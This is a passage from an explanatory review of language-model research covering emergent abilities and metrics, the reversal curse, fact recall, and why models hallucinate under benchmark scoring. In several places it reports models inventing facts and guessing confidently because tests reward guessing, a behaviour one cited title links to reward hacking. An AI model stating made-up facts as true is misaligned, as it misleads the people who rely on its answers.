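A score that gives partial credit behaves differently. Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the answer. Its average is roughly L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. For an answer of five tokens:

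| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

From the first row to the second, the chance of getting one token right less than doubles, but the chance of getting the whole answer right grows nineteenfold.

Suppose the loss on this task follows a power law, falling to a quarter of its value with every tenfold increase in weights. If the smallest model gets each token right 6% of the time, the next three sizes get it right 50%, 84% and 96% of the time. Their accuracy on whole answers is about one in a million for the smallest model, then 3%, 42% and 81%. The loss falls at the same rate from each size to the next, but the graph of whole-answer accuracy appears to show an ability appearing suddenly.

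Small tests and the scarcity of large models make the rise look even sharper. A test with 100 questions cannot measure an accuracy of 0.1%, so a weak model that would occasionally succeed appears to have no ability. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion weights, so any improvement across that range appeared as a single step.

Multiple-choice questions require only one correct token, so p^L cannot explain a jump there, but a threshold can. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.49. It picks the wrong answer and scores 0. At 0.51, it picks the right answer and scores 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score grows as a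 log s + b with scale s and a test records only whether that score exceeds a threshold τ. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 while the hidden score rises steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the tokens of an answer are not independent. If each digit were independent and equally hard, GPT-3's 80% accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 70% on five-digit sums. It scored about 10%, so each digit must get harder as the numbers grow longer. This does not refute the argument, which compares models of different sizes on the same task, but it does mean that p has to be measured separately for each task.

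### The tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models that the public could query in March 2023, which had between 350 million and 175 billion weights. They asked for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. For longer answers, whole-answer accuracy rose suddenly with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smaller models scored above chance on whole answers. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as p^L predicts.

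The analysis of BIG-bench mostly had to rely on published scores. BIG-bench measures suddenness by dividing the total rise in a model family's scores by the size of a typical step (the square root of the median squared step). Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 40/10 = 4, while scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 41 give 40/1 = 40. At most 5 of the 39 scoring methods ever produced high values. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because those two may also be the methods BIG-bench tasks use most.

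A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. On tasks where its multiple-choice scores had jumped, its Brier scores improved without a jump.

The researchers then deliberately made abilities appear suddenly in image models, where nobody had reported such jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Models that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on single characters, but abruptly when scored on getting several right in a row. These results show that the scoring method can create a jump, though not that it created every jump in language models.

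They also warned about chance. With about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families, some combinations will look sudden by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities, and claims only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer made a stronger claim, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

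### When only a complete answer is useful

A five-digit sum is wrong if even one digit is wrong, so someone using a model for bookkeeping gains little when the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The model becomes much more useful to them when whole answers start to come out right. Exact match is therefore the better measure for that person, and the model's usefulness does rise suddenly, even if its per-digit accuracy rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgments have thresholds of this kind.

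Their argument weakens the claim that the rise is unpredictable even more. If p follows a smooth curve that researchers can measure in small models, they can estimate in advance when p^L will become useful. Later methods for forecasting scores build on similar ideas. But researchers have to choose the task and measure p before the larger model exists, and nobody was doing that for most of the tasks people later gave GPT-3.

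Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the choice of metric was only a partial explanation, because scores also jumped on many classification tasks, and they could not use the gradual improvement in loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise.

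### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for sudden change without relying on exact match or model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them at regular intervals on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text.

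Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve test sets, including TriviaQA, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the right token, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems.

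Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss was near 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they showed why this can mislead. With four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that can't identify the right answers but favours some options will have a Brier score worse than 0.75. Its score improves towards 0.75 as it spreads probability more evenly across the options, even if it gets no better at identifying the right answers. The models did better than 0.75 only past the threshold. A smooth Brier curve, like the ones Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, may therefore include some improvement unrelated to identifying the right answers.

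The threshold also explains why an ability can seem to belong to large models. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of weights N as

loss = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α,

where L∞ is a minimum that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting the loss equal to a threshold η and solving for N gives the smallest model with the ability:

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

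Training on more text lowers the loss too, so a smaller model can also reach η.

Scores began to rise gradually at the threshold, whereas Wei's definition might suggest a sudden jump. The researchers tried continuous measures only on the two exams. They marked the maths problems by exact match, so the p^L argument applies to those results. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenization, so other developers cannot use it to predict when an ability will appear.

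### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Almost all of these studies trained one model at each size. Training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) how much of the suddenness comes from the seed.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded grew gradually as the models got larger.

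An invented example shows how this can look like emergence. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score over many runs rises evenly, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might well get 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability emerged at the third size. With other seeds, it could find the jump at a different size, or find that a larger model scores lower. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave almost straight lines and others gave sharp jumps on the same task.

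They checked that exact-match scoring had not created the two groups. For each answer they took the largest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure that still reflects whether the whole answer is right, and the two groups remained. They also found a real minimum size for learning to add longer numbers. Models with a single layer never learned, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger still, so a single run at each size would overestimate the minimum.

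Full training runs of large models are too expensive to repeat dozens of times, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, an existing family of models, replaced part of the upper layers with random weights, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, and the split was also visible in their loss. All the copies with 1.5 billion weights scored around chance or better.

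The split in the smaller copies mainly reflected whether they had learned to reply with one of the options, rather than how much they knew. Those that had not learned this scored near 0%, below the 25% that guessing earns, while the others scored 25% or more. The MMLU jumps in earlier studies may therefore have come partly from models learning how to answer a multiple-choice exam. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this for their own models, whose scores on a set of reading questions with the same format and worked examples improved from the start. They think the difference is that MMLU's questions are harder.

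### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Part of the disagreement is over what "emergence" means, which no experiment can settle. Wei and colleagues' definition requires only that small models lack an ability and large ones have it. Schaeffer and colleagues were challenging a stronger claim, that a model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably. An ability that grows slowly from nothing over a thousandfold increase in size meets Wei and colleagues' definition but doesn't support the stronger claim. Du and colleagues define emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that emergence means a new capability, however the score changes, and that the only way to identify one is to find out what changed inside the network.

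The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how well a model must perform to count as having it. Wei and colleagues put the start of GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion weights, where it got 8% of additions right, but a user would probably have put it at 175 billion.

Another claim is that emergent abilities are really in-context learning, the skill of picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language together account for the reported abilities. Brown and colleagues had found that larger models make better use of examples, so this explanation identifies a skill that improved with scale but leaves open whether the improvement was sudden.

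Whether performance still changes abruptly when researchers use continuous measures, enough questions and more than one training run depends on the task. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic seems to come mostly from exact-match scoring and the gap between the model sizes OpenAI trained. The threshold on the two exams remained when the measure changed, and so did the split between seeds. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that other sharp transitions appear in continuous measures within single training runs.

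Wei and colleagues described differences between models of different sizes, which is slightly different from a sharp change during one model's training. Du and colleagues' results connect the two, since a model can pass the same loss threshold by being larger or by training for longer. According to the 2026 review, it is still an open question whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in the model's internal mechanism. No one knows how often an ability in the largest models is due to a lucky random seed, because the only direct test would be to train the same model many times.

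## Facts that models cannot reach and facts they invent, 2023–2026

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it failed when researchers asked for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Larger models had gained new skills and many more facts, but they could not always produce the facts stored in their weights. A model that cannot produce a fact often makes one up. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination.

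### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the Tom Cruise failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with facts no model could have seen. They used GPT-4 to invent people with a name and a description, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on short documents that stated each fact in 30 wordings. The name always came first for 30 of the people, and the description always came first for another 30. For a third group, separate documents gave the name and description in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

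| Order in training | Accuracy when the question keeps that order | Accuracy when it reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name.

Because exact matching can hide gradual progress, the researchers also measured the probability of the right name. After a description from the name-first group, it was no more probable than a random name in GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. A Llama model failed in the same way, and so did a version trained on a dataset more than ten times as large. Models could work out that B is A if the prompt itself contained "A is B", so the problem lay in what they retained from training.

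The test on real people started with 1,000 popular celebrities. GPT-4 correctly named their parents 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs that it had got right in this direction. When given the parent's name from each of those pairs, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

This evidence is less direct, because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, but Llama models without that kind of training showed the same gap.

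Berglund and colleagues only sketch the cause. When a model trains on "A is B", the update makes B more likely after A, perhaps by adding information about B to the representation of A. The update need not add information about A to the representation of B, because the model did not have to predict A from B.

If this is right, a different training task should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, got about 80% on a reversed task where Llama got 0%. A modified form of training raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models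 trained with the same amount of computation.

Golovneva and colleagues also explain why trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not solve the problem. A few people and things come up constantly, but most come up very rarely, so the training data may state many facts in only one order.

### Encoded facts that models fail to recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests whether missing facts are still the main reason for wrong answers. One question is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a model doesn't answer "Oasis", its weights may not encode the fact, or they may encode it but the question fails to bring it out. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as the same mistake.

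The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. To see whether a model encodes a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The model had to complete the sentence in one task and answer a question placed after the text in the other. A fact counted as encoded if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on either task. The model had to answer without a chain of thought so that it could not deduce the fact instead of recalling it.

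To see whether the model could recall the fact, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two were direct, asking for whichever name came second in the source, and two were reverse, asking for the one that came first. Each pair had one question close to the article's wording and one in more natural language. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four by the same majority rule. They repeated these questions with a chain of thought, which gave five possible profiles:

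| Profile | Encoded? | Recalled without a chain of thought? | Recalled with one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The 13 models came from Google's Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Gemma 3 families and from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families. Another model graded more than 4 million answers. When the researchers compared its grades with those of a model from a rival developer, the two agreed 98.2% of the time.

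Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without a chain of thought, and 11% to 12% with one. For GPT-5.2, recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the facts it did not know. Increasing the size of the Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but recall failures became more common.

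Models struggled most with facts from little-read Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. In the strongest models, rarity seems to reduce recall more than storage, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Earlier studies had often attributed failures on rare facts to limited capacity.

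Reverse questions were still harder, but far less so than in Berglund and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. The gap disappeared when the models chose from four options. In this format, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that these models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer when the question is reversed.

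None of 104 statistical comparisons found a significant difference in scores between the wording close to the article and the natural wording. Short factual questions may therefore be less sensitive to wording than the customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased. However, the comparisons used overall distributions of scores, so they could miss individual facts that a model recalled in only one wording.

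Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task and question, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%, which is close to the actual results. This calculation exaggerates the effect because real questions about the same fact are not independent. GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of encoded facts when only direct questions counted.

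The effect of a chain of thought is better evidence that the test detects something real. It let models trained to reason recall 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and no more than a fifth of those they did not encode. It also helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on obscure facts and 11 on popular ones, and the gap between GPT-5's direct and reverse scores fell from 9 points to 2.

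### Why a chain of thought helps with one-step facts

A chain of thought has an obvious use in two-hop questions, but it is less obvious why it should help a model remember a single fact, such as where Oasis first played. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with reasoning on or off. The study used 1,000 questions built from templates and 1,000 checked questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024.

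They first asked whether reasoning reaches new answers or only makes likely ones more likely. If an answer has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The advantage of reasoning persisted up to 100 attempts and often widened. For Qwen3-32B on the SimpleQA questions, reasoning nearly doubled some of the scores. Within 100 attempts, an answer with a 5% chance per attempt is almost certain to turn up, while one with a 0.1% chance turns up less than 10% of the time. The advantage would therefore have shrunk with more attempts if reasoning only promoted answers that were already fairly likely.

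Breaking questions into steps does not seem to explain this. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions needed only one step, and the more complex ones did not appear to benefit more, though there were too few of them to rule out a larger benefit.

One possible explanation is that more tokens allow more computation, regardless of their content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. Because switching reasoning on might have been enough to improve accuracy, they also tried using the sentence only once. This helped less, so the length itself mattered.

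On SimpleQA, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to hurt performance. No amount of filler matched real reasoning over many attempts, but it came close on a single attempt. Real reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a later part of the study, so filler appears to account for most of the gain there.

The other explanation concerns the content of the model's reasoning, which contained few deductions on these questions but often listed related facts. The researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. The model did considerably better with this list than with meaningless text of similar length. On the template questions, it did as well with the list as with normal reasoning, using far fewer tokens.

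When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra, but given filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call the list's effect factual priming, by analogy with the way one idea helps a person remember related ones.

The related facts come from the same model, so they can be wrong too. The researchers collected 100 chains of thought for each question and used a model with web search to check every fact in them. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the chains whose facts were all correct led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

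Hard questions may produce both invented facts and wrong answers, which would create a difference like this even if the invented facts did not cause the wrong answers. But when chains for the same question were compared, those with invented facts still reached the right answer less often. This comparison is not conclusive, because it relies on the slope of a line fitted to noisy percentages, and noise alone can flatten such a line. In a simulation, keeping only chains with correct facts raised SimpleQA accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but this required many attempts and a checker with web search.

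### Why training produces guesses

A model that cannot recall a fact may invent one instead of saying so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) argues that pretraining produces factual errors even when the training text contains none. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no factual errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Pretraining rewards matching the text, which includes stating birthdays as often and as confidently as people do.

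Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. They imagine a test that is half statements from the training text and half random errors, and turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

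error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share s of all errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it must write them more than a share s of the time.
2. Suppose the classifier wrongly rejects statements that make up a share r of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about a share r of what it writes also falls below the cutoff. The valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest is errors.
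3. Each kind of statement is half the test, so the classifier's error rate is (s + r)/2. Adding the first two results gives the bound.

The term δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in step 2, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the training text never gave someone's birthday, no classifier can tell the right date from the others, so any classifier's error rate is close to one half. The model's error rate when it gives a date must therefore be close to 1.

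How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text, which can be estimated from how many appear only once. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing then suggests that about a fifth of further questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The model should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

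The bound is approximate, with a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million. The bound applies only to facts with no pattern to learn and to models that have not been trained further.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

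Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence level t in the instructions and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. They want established tests to adopt this rule, because a few specialist tests of hallucination would carry little weight against all the others.

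### How much of the problem the theory explains

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but does not separate them in an experiment. Calderon and colleagues' results also limit how much the pretraining argument can explain, because that argument concerns facts a model could not have learned, and most of GPT-5.2's failures on Wikipedia facts involved facts it had encoded. The argument about grading still applies to these failures, since a model that cannot recall a fact can abstain even if its weights encode it.

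Others doubt that incentives are the problem. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, quoted in Illinois Tech library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, argue that language models are designed only to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. That is a fair description of the pretraining task, and Kalai and colleagues' proof starts from much the same point, but it does not mean that every model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else.

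*Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an article in Live Science, also raises a commercial objection, that people would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. The 30% is an assumption about what users would ask, and the prediction about their reaction is plausible but untested. Kalai and colleagues' rule would at least let a developer set a low confidence threshold for casual use and a high one for medical questions.

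Search helps when the answer is on a page the model can find. If the search fails, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

### Scoring wrong answers separately from abstentions

The 2024 paper on SimpleQA had already suggested subtracting points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a larger test around that idea, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The models had no search or other tools and were told that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer.

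A grading model marks each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The three scores are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 15. Its accuracy is 60%, and its index is 60 − 25 = 35. Its hallucination rate is 25/(25 + 15) = 62.5%, because it gave a wrong answer to 25 of the 40 questions it did not get right. This rate is easy to mistake for the share of its answers that are false, which is 25/85, or 29%. The table compares the model with three other hypothetical models.

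| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 62.5% | 35 |
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 18.2% | 35 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The third model has the worst possible hallucination rate but the best index. The first two have the same index, but someone who must act on the answers without checking them would probably prefer the second. The index subtracts one point per mistake, which corresponds to a confidence level of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' rule. At 90%, each mistake would subtract nine points, and the first model would score −165 and the second −45, both below the model that never answers.

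When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score for abstaining on every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) had said two months earlier that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less. On the test, GPT-5 tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of such errors, at 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

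The latest table, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), shows much higher scores. Where a source gives only two of the three scores, the third is calculated from index/100 = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy) and is marked "about" in the table below.

| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | About 49% | 4.8 |
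| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | About −10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | About 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Late 2026 | 68% | About 69% | 46 |

The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the improvement is probably larger than the table shows.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model in the latest table, but it gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it can't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but gets only about 5% of all questions wrong, compared with about 22% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, has a hallucination rate of 4%, but it is not among the top three on the index, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

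Such low rates are hard to reconcile with the view that language models inevitably invent facts, and they fit Kalai and colleagues' claim that models can learn to abstain. However, the rates come from a test that tells models to abstain when unsure, an instruction people seldom add to everyday questions. Nobody has shown that changes in scoring caused the improvement. At least one general ranking has adopted this kind of scoring. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main index and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining.

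## How people judge where a model will succeed, 2023–2026

A consultant who asks a chatbot to analyse a client's sales can't look up a published hallucination rate for that task, so they have to guess whether the model can do it, usually from how it did on something else. The experiment that gave the "jagged technological frontier" its name shows the harm a wrong guess can do.

### Consultants with and without GPT-4

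Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of its non-managerial consultants. Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Results counted towards bonuses, so they had a reason to be careful.

About half of them developed a new shoe for a niche market, in 18 steps that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts for this work.

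The other half advised the head of an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the right answer. GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand when someone simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
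|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence and persuasiveness out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, GPT-4 raised quality by about 32% on average and cut completion time by about a quarter. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained the most. Business students had graded the work, so the researchers also asked footwear design experts to grade it, and their grades showed slightly larger gains.

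On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were right about 19 percentage points less often than those without it, but graders who did not know the right answer found their reports more persuasive. Even wrong recommendations scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher when consultants had used AI, so a manager reading one would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

The guidance seems to have worsened results on the brand case, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

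The brand case showed that many skilled consultants went along with a wrong answer from GPT-4 on a problem that most of their colleagues solved unaided. GPT-4's own failure is not a finding, because the researchers adjusted the case until the model struggled with it. One case chosen this way can't show how much of a consultant's ordinary work lies outside the frontier, or whether AI helps or harms over a typical week. The scores also can't show whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much or just wanted to save effort.

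Other studies suggest that this harm also occurs in other settings. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite Choi and Schwarcz's experiment with law exams, in which AI greatly helped the weakest students but lowered the scores of the strongest. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that AI tends to help more with producing content than with making decisions.

The size of the loss applies to the April 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model might solve the brand case, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that any task can move inside the frontier when a new model is released. The consultants would then have to relearn what to delegate.

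### From one answer to the next

People often judge a model from a handful of answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and then asked again about the first. Their dataset contains 18,972 such judgments, using questions from MMLU and from especially hard BIG-bench tasks.

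For most random pairs of questions, people's second estimate was the same as their first. The researchers therefore trained BERT to find pairs that would change people's estimates and used more of those, so the collection overstates how often people generalise.

When people did generalise from one answer to another question, they followed a pattern. A wrong answer in chemistry lowered their expectations for a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom didn't change their expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's minds, especially when the question was easy. After learning these patterns, BERT ranked a pair of questions where people changed their minds above one where they didn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right.

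These habits would work well if models' abilities followed human patterns. Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how the habits can fail when they don't. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who tries the second concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If these come up equally often, the model gets a third of them wrong, even though it can do more than the first.

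To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's expectations with the results of eight models. If b is the probability people give to a right answer, and y is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The number α is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if b is greater than α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the maximum is always 1.

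| Confidence needed before using the model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion weights | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% level and the worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, so that people give them work they can't do.

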